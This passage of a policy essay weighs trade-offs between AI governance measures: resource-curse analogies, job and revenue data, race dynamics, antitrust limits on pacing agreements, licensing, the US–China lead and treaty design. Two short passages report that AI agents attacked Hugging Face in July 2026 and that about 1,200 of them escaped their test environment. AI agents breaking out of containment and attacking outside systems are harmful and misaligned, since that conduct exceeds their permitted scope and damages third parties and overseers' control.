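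Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods and checked whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on resources. They found no such pattern, and many of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

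Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined this evidence in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the industry from foreign companies and began to collect the profits themselves. A long historical series that mixes the periods before and after this change can hide the effect.

If that is right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that collects most of them, through taxes or ownership, would resemble an oil state. If the companies keep the profits, the government still depends on its citizens' taxes, and the companies gain the independence that oil gave rulers. We can then learn little about the government from the analogy, although the companies might use their money to influence it.

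The countries that Drago and Laine discuss also differ a great deal from one another.

| Country | Approximate share of state revenue from oil or mining | Political and economic outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30% | Stable democracy, with a state fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 33% | Long conflict, with 73.5% of people living on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |
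| Saudi Arabia | 75% | Monarchy that is now trying to diversify its economy |

Hadshar offers two explanations for Norway's success. The country may have had strong institutions before it found oil, or its share of revenue from oil may be too low to do much harm. The Congo counts against the second explanation, because it depends on resources about as much as Norway does. But the two countries differ in wealth, history and exposure to war, so the comparison can't prove that institutions made the difference.

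A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, is more encouraging for established democracies. Most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Several of the leading AI developers are in the United States, which has a long history of elections. But Hadshar worries that AI could eventually provide nearly all of a state's revenue, far more than oil ever provided in Norway.

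Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither country was a democracy, so a government that doesn't let its people choose who rules can look after them or neglect them.

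Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis therefore had some leverage even though their ruler did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would sway a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots and put down an uprising with drones. They also note that a ruler who provides welfare under threat can take it away later.

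Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil states still need some people to run ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it would not run out. These differences are good reasons to worry, but they also make oil states like Norway and Oman less useful as evidence about AI. The record of oil states supports the idea that a government's source of income can affect how it treats people, but we can't use it to estimate how large AI's effect would be.

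### What jobs and company revenues show in 2026

Job loss should appear first among young workers, since pyramid replacement starts with junior hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. The first version of their research, from August 2025, found a relative decline of 13% using records from ADP, a large American payroll company.

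The widening gap fits what Drago and Laine would expect, but it is far from proof that AI is replacing young workers. The 2025 study compared workers within the same firms, which rules out causes that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but not every cause that affects junior programmers in particular, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. A 19% gap also does not mean that 19% of young people are out of work, since many could have taken other jobs. As the title suggests, most workers have not been displaced, so they still have the leverage their work gives them.

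Drago and Laine propose watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022. In their view, a shift towards the revenue mix of an oil state would be a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

The United States is still a long way from that. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on a single one. If both figures are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year. Even if the federal government took all of it, that would be less than 3% of the roughly $5 trillion it raises. A tax at the normal 21% corporate rate would bring in about 0.6%, even if the companies had no costs to deduct.

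To provide 30% of federal revenue at that rate, AI companies would need taxable profits of about $7 trillion a year. Their profits are far below that, even counting chipmakers and cloud companies, which also profit from AI. Fear of losing AI taxes is therefore a poor explanation of how Congress behaves today. But AI companies' revenue is growing so quickly that the calculation is worth repeating every year.

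AI money could affect elections long before governments depend on it for revenue, because influencing elections takes much less money than funding a government. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. That sum is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in each year. The fund's size is evidence of its backers' ambitions but doesn't show that they have succeeded, and they didn't need mass unemployment to raise the money.

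### Why people might keep control

One objection is that people would still own companies and elect governments. An AI system can manage a pension fund, but the fund's members own the shares and can sue if someone takes them. Voters who dislike what is happening can elect a government that stops it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these rights depend on the institutions that AI would weaken. Ownership is only useful if courts enforce it, and a vote is only useful if the winner can change policy. An owner may also let AI make every investment decision because rivals who do so earn more, and would then still own the assets without deciding how to invest them. Hadshar adds that people who can neither strike nor rebel against an automated army have little recourse if a government ignores them.

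These replies are more convincing for a distant future than for the next few years. Most voters still have jobs, and they could win laws now that would be much harder to win after they had lost their leverage. Hadshar thinks some workers may gain leverage before they lose it. If AI takes over office work before robots can do manual work, employers may need manual workers more than ever. This would give people extra time to strengthen their institutions.

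Workers could lose power even if growth makes almost everyone richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. If AI multiplies output by ten but reduces the workers' share to 10%, they receive 100 units, two thirds more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

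Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the gains, but she isn't sure they would share them with poorer countries, given how little rich countries give in aid today. She also thinks people who live on handouts have less protection than people who can withhold their labour. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic and argue that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income might fall behind states that didn't. That depends on how easily AI companies could move abroad, which Drago and Laine do not estimate.

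Perhaps the most natural objection is that almost nobody wants to lose power, so people would coordinate to stop it. Politicians, investors and today's millionaires all have something to lose. Hadshar replies that they might fail because events could move too fast, or because people might not understand what was happening until too late. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's means of resisting are also under pressure, because companies have a growing incentive and ability to influence governments and public opinion.

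This reply explains why coordination would be difficult but doesn't show that it would fail. Workers won shorter hours and safer factories from much richer employers. But those workers could strike, and the argument is that AI would take that power away. So we can't infer from the history of labour movements whether people without jobs could do the same.

The argument also depends on how far AI progress goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stopped once AI could do most office work but little manual work, millions of people would keep their leverage, and the later steps might never happen. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires many small improvements that together let AI replace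 people in most roles, though it does not require any single breakthrough.

### How a larger prize could speed up the race

Job loss could also feed back into the AI race, because much of the prize is money that employers now pay to workers, and the prize grows as AI becomes able to do more jobs. Drago and Laine link to an estimate by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. A developer that captured 1% of American wages would take in $180 billion a year, more than the reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

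Teams in a race take more risks when the gap between winning and losing grows relative to what they would lose in a disaster. A larger prize does not automatically have this effect. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, doubling every payoff leaves risk-taking unchanged, because a disaster then destroys twice as much. Automation would encourage more risk-taking if the first company to replace a profession kept most of the profits, but not if several companies could offer the same service and competition drove prices down.

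The model by Fudenberg and Koh further supports the link. In the earlier example, firms would race if the hazard was below 5% a year, however much they trusted each other. If automating more jobs doubled the effect of a firm's progress on its own profit and on its rival's, that threshold would rise to 10%. At a hazard of 8%, two firms that could previously have agreed to slow down would now race.

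There is less evidence from actual behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han gave the winners in their experiment the same £2 prize in every group, so their results cannot show whether people take more risks for a larger prize. The labs' conduct is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly in the summer of 2026, yet the company paused some of its training, probably because its agents had just attacked Hugging Face. An experiment that varied the prize but kept the danger fixed would be cheap and would at least show whether the effect exists in a simple game.

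Investors pay for the profits they expect, so if the effect exists, a convincing demonstration that AI can do a profession's work could intensify the race years before anyone in that profession loses a job.

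## Checking whether a remedy for one risk worsens another

A tax on AI profits would reduce the reward that labs compete for, and the revenue could support people who lose their jobs. It would also give the government a reason to keep AI companies profitable when its own regulator wants to slow them down. Medical and environmental regulators have dealt with side effects like this for decades. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a method for finding them, which they call risk trade-off analysis.

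### How risk trade-off analysis works

Graham and Wiener use "target risk" for the risk that officials set out to reduce, and "countervailing risk" for one that their measure creates or increases. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of their book, describes their four types of trade-off. The examples here apply those types to AI.

| | Falls on the same people | Falls on other people |
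|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | Offset: a law makes labs spend more on safety, and they race faster | Transfer: one country limits dangerous training, and labs do it in another |
| Different kind of risk | Substitution: a government merges labs to slow a race, and its citizens face a company that nobody can check | Transformation: a country taxes AI companies to support its workers, and they move to a poorer country whose government comes to depend on them |

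Graham's example is the American fuel economy standard for cars. Better mileage made driving cheaper, so people drove more. The standard also raised the price of new cars, which encouraged people to keep old ones that burned more fuel. Both effects offset some of the fuel savings. Manufacturers also built smaller cars, which raised the risk of injury and death in crashes.

Some countervailing risks are too small to matter. According to another chapter, toxins in fish add a minute risk of cancer, but switching to fish from a fattier diet can reduce the risk of heart disease by far more. Almost any measure has some side effect, so its designer has to compare how much risk it removes with how much it adds.

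Graham and Wiener think regulators most often go wrong by ignoring countervailing risks, especially those outside their remit. An agency with a duty to prevent AI accidents, for example, may have no duty to consider whether its rules leave only two companies in business. Esty finds their advice to treat the "whole patient" too abstract to be useful. He also describes a proposal in Congress for analyses with 23 criteria, which would have applied to any rule that cost more than $1 million. He thought its purpose was to obstruct the environmental regulator. A check on AI measures should be short enough that nobody can use it to block every rule:

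1. What does the instrument do to each of the four risks?
2. Who gains power from it?
3. Where does the restrained activity move?

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), Paz argues that regulation often displaces harm instead of eliminating it. Companies may split a system into parts to stay below a threshold, or move work to places where officials can't see it. Paz offers no data on how often this happens. Whipple also warned about displacement in *Redistributing Risk* (1985), but thought that many, if not most, safety measures worked without conspicuously shifting risk.

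Displacement also has to be large to cancel a measure's benefit. If a limit stops 100 dangerous training runs and 40 of them restart abroad, total risk still falls unless each restarted run is at least 2.5 times as dangerous as before. Someone who claims that a limit will only move the problem should say roughly how much of it will move and where.

### Fewer labs, or labs that agree to slow down

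In Gan's model, labs race more slowly when there are fewer of them, so a government might merge labs or license only two. Whoever ran the remaining labs would gain power over their customers, including governments. Officials would also have fewer experts at rival labs to consult about a lab's claims. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition more favourably. One argument for that view is that customers can leave a company whose models misbehave only if there is a competitor they can switch to.

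An agreement between separate labs to slow down may be easier to reverse than a merger, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that such a deal could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research would cover it only partly.

Good intentions give competitors little protection under antitrust law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts a case in which American engineers argued before the Supreme Court that price competition in their profession was unsafe. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law. The paper adds that competitors can still collaborate lawfully in other ways.

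The legal risk depends on what the labs agree on. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this does not necessarily settle whether labs may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them. The risk of agreeing on common safety thresholds falls somewhere between the two. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

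On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for coordinated pacing, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce that law, was unsympathetic, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so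 this is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

Felstead (2025) takes the problem more seriously in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, because fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited antitrust exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would help labs warn one another but would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

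David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if they are worried. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he calls them a duopoly and tells them to stop pretending they need permission to "form a cartel". He is right that either company can lawfully slow down alone. But each would then rely on the other to do the same, and in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

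A legislature can avoid most of this conflict by setting a legal limit on speed. The labs would remain separate and would obey a statute instead of making a private agreement. If inspectors confirmed compliance, the labs would not have to exchange their plans. The limit should expire unless the legislature renews it, because companies that benefit from slower competition may want to keep it after the danger has passed.

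### Publishing models and findings

Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks favours wide distribution of models because he considers frontier AI too powerful to centralise. Publishing a model also lets outsiders examine it and small companies build on it. Another argument comes from Gan's model, since labs that shared every capability finding immediately would have no lead to race for.

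But criminals and hostile states can download a published model's weights too, and the developer can't take the weights back. Amodei also doubts that publication spreads power as far as its supporters hope, because training and running a model still take computing hardware. A school and a cloud company could download the same file, but only the cloud company could run a million copies.

Restricting a model gives power to whoever controls access to it. Members of a consortium called Project Glasswing use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central notes that their access is exclusive and that the model is far more capable than any available to the public. The White House then asked Anthropic not to expand access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority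 to block a release and no fixed threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

The power also affects other countries. In June 2026, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Kahn cites a report that the British government has since been assessing how much harm losing access to American models would do.

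Labs could reduce the conflict by publishing safety findings immediately while holding back methods that make models more capable. A regulator could also delay the release of weights until defenders had fixed the flaws the model can find. If a model must stay restricted, a law should set out who can use it and who hears appeals. Journalists, courts and independent researchers should be among the users, because they need comparable tools to check the companies and governments that already have access.

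### Licences, audits and the charge of regulatory capture

Licences and audits have fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. A developer with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. A rule that treated both the same would therefore give the larger company an advantage.

Critics suspect that AI companies seek regulation to shut out competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it covers instead of the public. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He believes Anthropic frightens officials into writing rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition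 from startups and open models. He later said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China carried on.

Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that thresholds can protect small developers. SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it.

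A revenue threshold helps startups, since the $50 million developer would pay nothing. But a mid-sized challenger with $500 million in revenue would still spend 1% of it on the same audit, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company pays. The threshold would also exempt a small company that has built a dangerous model. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would solve both problems, because the regulator could then inspect every dangerous model while the largest companies paid most of the cost.

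Kahn compares AI with food safety. Large restaurant chains probably comply with the rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison slightly understates how much regulation could reduce competition in AI, because a new restaurant needs far less money than a frontier lab. There would be few frontier labs even without rules, so losing one or two would matter much more.

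Sacks's accusation is mostly about motive, which is a poor guide to a rule's effects. A company may support a rule because it hurts competitors, and the rule may still prevent accidents. A better guide is whether companies just above the threshold close or sell themselves to larger rivals after the rule takes effect.

The effect of a rule also depends on who writes it and who does the auditing. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House Accord of September 2026 describes safety teams and board committees that its six signatories already have. A law that copied it would cost them little, while smaller developers would have to create these teams and committees. Sacks also disputes the independence of METR, which he says has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Whether or not he is right, a developer would have less influence over its auditors if the regulator chose and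 paid them.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval process. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. Liability puts fewer fixed costs on small developers than a licence does. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and a small company that caused a disaster could never pay for the damage.

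### Whether restraint in one country hands the lead to another

If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, the Chinese labs may take the lead. The race would then continue under the Chinese government's rules, and Americans would have given up influence over it.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that Chinese labs were 6 to 7 months behind. It thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The reasoning draws on estimates by IFP, an American think tank:

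1. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs.
2. Past progress suggests that this advantage should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, wins back about 6.5 of those months.
4. Chinese labs gain a little more in other ways, such as by stealing secrets or buying training data after the price has fallen.

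A lab that follows another tends to slow down when the leader does, because it has less to copy. If American labs held back each new model for another six months, Chinese labs would wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects delayed releases to roughly preserve the American lead. It expects limits on computing power to shrink that lead, but probably not eliminate it.

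IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the lead would shrink. A 16-fold computing advantage is four doublings and gives American labs a 13-month lead before distillation, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. If the labs gave up half their computing power, that lead would fall to just under 10 months. Distillation would then leave a little over 3 months if it still cut the lead by 6.5 months, or about 5 months if it cut the lead in half.

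These estimates are uncertain. The figure for the current gap relies on work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which dates models by their public release. American labs often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead. That would raise Epoch's average from seven months to about nine, which is more than the headline figure. Evidence on distillation is also scarce.

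American labs are trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cuts the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If this works, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but they will also have less reason to slow down when American labs do. A 12-month American pause could then use up most of a 13-month lead.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a smaller gap of 3 to 6 months, but also expects the gap to stay about the same size. It estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without export controls, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. The contest at the frontier may also not be the most important one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers China most likely to dominate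 in AI applications, partly because it is already ahead in most advanced manufacturing.

An agreement that also bound China would largely remove the conflict. Without one, the United States could start with delayed releases, tighten its controls on chips, and review the gap every few months. But with delayed releases, labs would use their best models internally for longer, where regulators and rivals can't see them, so the delay should come with inspections.

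### When governments police false content

A law against false content requires someone to decide what is false. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 gives this power to ministers, who can order a correction or a removal. People who receive an order can challenge it in court. The main argument for giving ministers this power is that they can act faster than courts. A fake video in which a bank's chief executive announces that the bank has failed could start a run on it before a judge had read the case.

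A minister could use the same power to suppress a true report about their own mistakes, such as leaked logs of an AI accident that the government had ignored. Removing claims could also leave the public worse informed, because people who distrust the government may take a removal as proof that a claim is true, then share it in private messages where nobody will correct it.

A legislature can limit officials' power and still let them respond fairly quickly. Officials could attach a correction at once but would need a court order to remove anything, except in an emergency, when they could remove it for a few hours without one. Ministers should have no power over claims about their own conduct, and the government should publish every order it makes. Digital signatures don't require anyone to decide what is true, but a government could use compulsory signatures to identify anonymous critics.

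### Taxing AI profits without depending on them

A tax on AI companies' profits to help displaced workers could make a government dependent on those profits. If the tax provided 20% of the government's revenue and a new safety limit cut the profits by a quarter, the government would lose 5% of its revenue. Its finance minister would then have a strong reason to oppose the limit. Writers who compare AI with oil worry about this kind of dependence.

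The government could put the money into an investment fund and spend only a small part each year, so that a bad year for AI companies would barely affect its budget. The fund should invest in much more than AI, or the government would still depend on the industry. But a fund would start slowly. Even $100 billion a year for ten years would build up only $1 trillion, before any investment returns. Spending 3% of that would provide $30 billion a year, or $3,000 each for ten million people. Workers who lose their jobs in the first few years would need support from ordinary taxes.

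A profit tax might also slow the race a little by reducing what the winner keeps, much as a windfall clause would. This only works if most labs pay the tax, and labs have a reason to move if one country taxes heavily and its neighbours do not.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would avoid many of these conflicts by relying less on restrictions. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. This would give societies time to build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They argue that most defences against phishing belong in email systems and browsers, because a model asked to write a polite business email has no information about whether the recipient is the target of a scam. They also warn that restricting powerful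 AI to a few organisations would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

Resilience does well on the three questions. If a government pays to fix hospital software, nobody gains a veto over AI models, and the fix doesn't restrict any activity that could then move elsewhere. The hospital would also be safer from human hackers.

The argument depends heavily on having enough time. Large American companies adopted AI quickly in 2026, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a company can try AI on a few tasks long before it reorganises its work.

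The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Holland & Knight estimates that about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and roughly 95% of them were running an internal OpenAI research model. Slow adoption gives no protection from a model that does damage before its release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security at both companies would have prevented the attack without limiting who can build AI.

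Resilience is weakest when defences take a long time to build or people cannot recover from the harm. A new vaccine, for example, could arrive too late to stop an engineered pandemic. In such cases, a restriction can give defenders time, as Project Glasswing does by letting its members search for flaws while few others can use Mythos. A designer should estimate how long defenders need and keep the restriction in place for that long.

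### The conflicts side by side

The brackets give the kind of evidence for each effect, and a dash means that there is no clear mechanism.

| Instrument | Racing | Degraded information | Power concentration | Economic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging labs or limiting their number | Lowers (formal model) | – | Raises (scenario) | – |
| Publishing models and findings | Lowers if labs publish everything at once; may raise if they don't (formal models) | Raises, by making fakes easier to produce (scenario) | Lowers, within limits set by computing power (scenario) | – |
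| Licences and audits | Little effect without a limit on speed (formal model) | Lowers, by informing regulators (observed conduct) | Raises unless small firms are exempt or pay less (scenario) | – |
| Limiting AI in one country | Lowers at home; uncertain abroad (rough estimates) | Raises if labs keep models internal for longer (formal model) | Moves power abroad if the country loses its lead (scenario) | Delays it (scenario) |
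| Policing false content | – | Could lower or raise (scenario) | Raises (scenario) | – |
| Taxing AI profits | Lowers slightly if most labs pay (formal model) | – | Raises if the state depends on the revenue (analogy with oil) | Lowers (scenario) |
| Strengthening society's defences | – | Lowers (scenario) | Little effect (scenario) | – |

The evidence is weakest for power concentration, the risk that these instruments most often increase. The increases from separate instruments could also add up. A government that licensed models, ordered the removal of false content and depended on AI taxes for revenue would control which systems people could use and what they could read about them, while having a financial interest in both. Each measure might pass review on its own, so reviewers should also ask the three questions about the whole package.

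## Choosing between one broad measure and several narrow ones

Even if reviewers have to judge measures as a package, a legislature can deal with several risks together without putting every measure into one law. A law can also be very long and still contain too few instruments to do its job. Economists have had a rule since the 1950s for how many instruments a policy needs.

### Counting instruments and targets

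Economists usually ask how a given set of policies will affect jobs and prices. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1952) instead started with the results a government wants and solved a set of equations to find the policies. According to the Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, he concluded that a government with several targets needs at least as many instruments.

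A hypothetical pacing rule limits how fast labs may develop AI. It reduces race risk but also protects the labs that are already ahead. A hypothetical oversight rule lets auditors and courts examine the labs. It reduces the concentration of power but slightly worsens the race, because labs learn from the audits how close their rivals are.

| One unit of | Change in race risk | Change in power concentration |
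|---|---|---|
| Pacing rule | −3 | +1 |
| Oversight rule | +0.5 | −2 |

The government wants to cut race risk by 3 and leave concentration unchanged. The pacing rule alone cannot do this, because any amount of it raises concentration. With both rules, the solution takes three steps:

1. Each unit of pacing raises concentration by 1, so the government needs half a unit of oversight to cancel it.
2. One unit of pacing and half a unit of oversight together cut race risk by 3 − 0.25, or 2.75.
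3. To cut it by 3, the government needs 3/2.75 times as much of each, which is about 1.09 units of pacing and 0.55 of oversight.

The instruments also have to be independent, meaning that their effects can't be essentially the same. Tobin (1990) argued in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* that fiscal and monetary policy aren't independent, because they affect employment and prices in much the same way. A government therefore can't use the pair to reach both full employment and stable prices. In AI, a cap on computing power and a cap on training time might have the same problem. If each cut race risk by 3 and raised concentration by 1, a government with both caps could not reduce race risk with any less concentration than a government with one.

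Measures that nearly copy each other are almost as bad as exact copies. If the second cap raised concentration by 0.8 instead of 1, the equations would have a solution, but it would require five units of the second cap and minus four of the first, and no legislature can enact a negative amount of a cap.

Tobin also advised governments to use a variety of instruments when they are unsure what each one does. That advice suits AI because the evidence on power concentration is mostly scenarios. If the pacing rule actually raises concentration by 2, the mix above would raise it by about 1.1, and the government would need 1.2 units of each rule to reach both targets. Pacing would hardly change, but oversight would have to more than double. Giving the overseers some reserve powers from the start would therefore be sensible.

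### Treating risks together without one law

Tinbergen's rule does not require both instruments to be in the same statute. Suppose two agencies each run one rule and watch only their own target. The pacing agency starts with one unit. The oversight agency sees concentration rise and responds with half a unit, which raises race risk by 0.25, so the pacing agency adds another 0.08 units. Each round cuts the error to a twelfth of its previous size. After two rounds, both agencies are within 1% of the right mix.

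This works because the side effects are small compared with the main effects. If the oversight rule raised race risk by 3 and the pacing rule raised concentration by 1.5, each round would remove only a quarter of the remaining error. At two years per round, the agencies would still be far from the right mix after eight years, and setting their rules together would work much better.

Two instruments need a joint decision if they have strong side effects on each other's targets. Other instruments can be chosen separately, which saves a lot of work. Tinbergen (1959) later pointed out that the work of designing a policy depends on how many aims and means it has.

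### One comprehensive law or treaty

The best reason to put several issues in one agreement is that the parties can trade. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding issues to a negotiation can make an agreement possible, but can also destroy one. In this invented example, two countries negotiate about AI, and the numbers show what each would gain or lose:

| Issue | Leading country | Following country |
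|---|---|---|
| Limit on development speed | −2 | +5 |
| Ban on stealing models | +4 | −1 |
| Common rules on political content | −3 | +1 |

The leading country would reject the speed limit on its own, and the following country would reject the ban on its own. A deal combining the two measures leaves the leader with +2 and the follower with +4, so both can sign. Adding the rules on content would leave the leader with −1, so it would refuse. Sebenius also warned that extra issues make a deal more complex and harder to negotiate, and that a powerful party can use them to gain at the other's expense.

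The Law of the Sea Convention is a real treaty of this kind. President Ronald Reagan said in a July 1982 statement (Reagan Library, 1982) that the United States had worked on it with more than 150 countries for over a decade, but he refused to sign because he objected to the part on deep seabed mining. Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, largely to meet such objections. According to ADST's *The Marooned Law of the Sea Treaty* (2016), a Senate committee unanimously recommended joining in 2004, but by 2016 the full Senate had not scheduled a vote.

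More than 160 countries did join, so the bundle worked for most of the world. But a treaty on the pace of AI development would achieve much less if the country with most of the leading labs stayed out because of a clause on another issue.

Measures that bundle several issues are also slow to negotiate and bring into force. Governments agreed in 2011 on the package of topics for a treaty to protect life in the high seas. IDDRI's *The Long and Winding Road* (2022) notes that the UN General Assembly decided to convene the negotiating conference only in December 2017, after more than ten years of discussions. The treaty came into force in January 2026.

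A comprehensive agreement can also be hard to correct. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that let rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. Studies suggested that perhaps two thirds or more of the scheme's credits did not represent real cuts, yet governments struggled to fix it. For years, the climate convention behind the protocol had no formal voting procedure, because adopting one required everyone's consent and oil exporters refused. Members of an AI treaty with the same requirement could be unable to update a technical threshold that everybody knew was out of date.

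### Separate measures and someone to watch the links

Keohane and Victor call the alternative a regime complex, a set of narrow, loosely connected institutions with no overall authority. The regime complex for climate included the UN treaties, World Bank funds, small clubs of countries and California's own limits on emissions.

Climate change is arguably several problems that need different institutions. Emissions are hard to control because each country would prefer the others to make the cuts. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth poses the opposite problem, because one country could do it alone and would be hard to stop. AI risks differ in the same way. To slow a race, every lab has to hold back, but to prevent an AI-enabled coup, a government has to stop one small group.

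Separate institutions can also make progress where the right people happen to meet. At the G20 summit of September 2009, energy was one of 17 issues, and governments made little headway on regulating emissions. But they agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and Keohane and Victor credit the G20's close contact with finance officials for this sort of progress.

Keohane and Victor (2011) argue that a regime complex, a loosely linked set of agreements and institutions, can work better than any climate treaty that governments would actually sign, though they don't claim it beats an ideal treaty. Its rules may contradict one another, and countries or companies may look for the most lenient forum. Even the best feasible arrangement may be inadequate. At the time, Keohane and Victor saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to limit warming to two degrees.

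*Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Abbott, 2013) proposes that leading organisations build stronger links between institutions and encourage new ones where there are gaps. This depends on organisations being willing to do the work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each financial regulator watched its own banks, insurers or markets, and few people had the job of watching how trouble could spread between them. After the crisis, governments went further than Abbott's proposal and created boards to do that job.

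| Board | Main powers | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (United States, 2010) | Can put a large financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision; can recommend stricter rules, which regulators must adopt or explain why not | The Treasury Secretary chairs it, so its priorities change with the administration |
| European Systemic Risk Board (EU, 2010) | Issues warnings, and recommendations that authorities must act on or explain why not | Cannot compel anyone, and has dozens of members |
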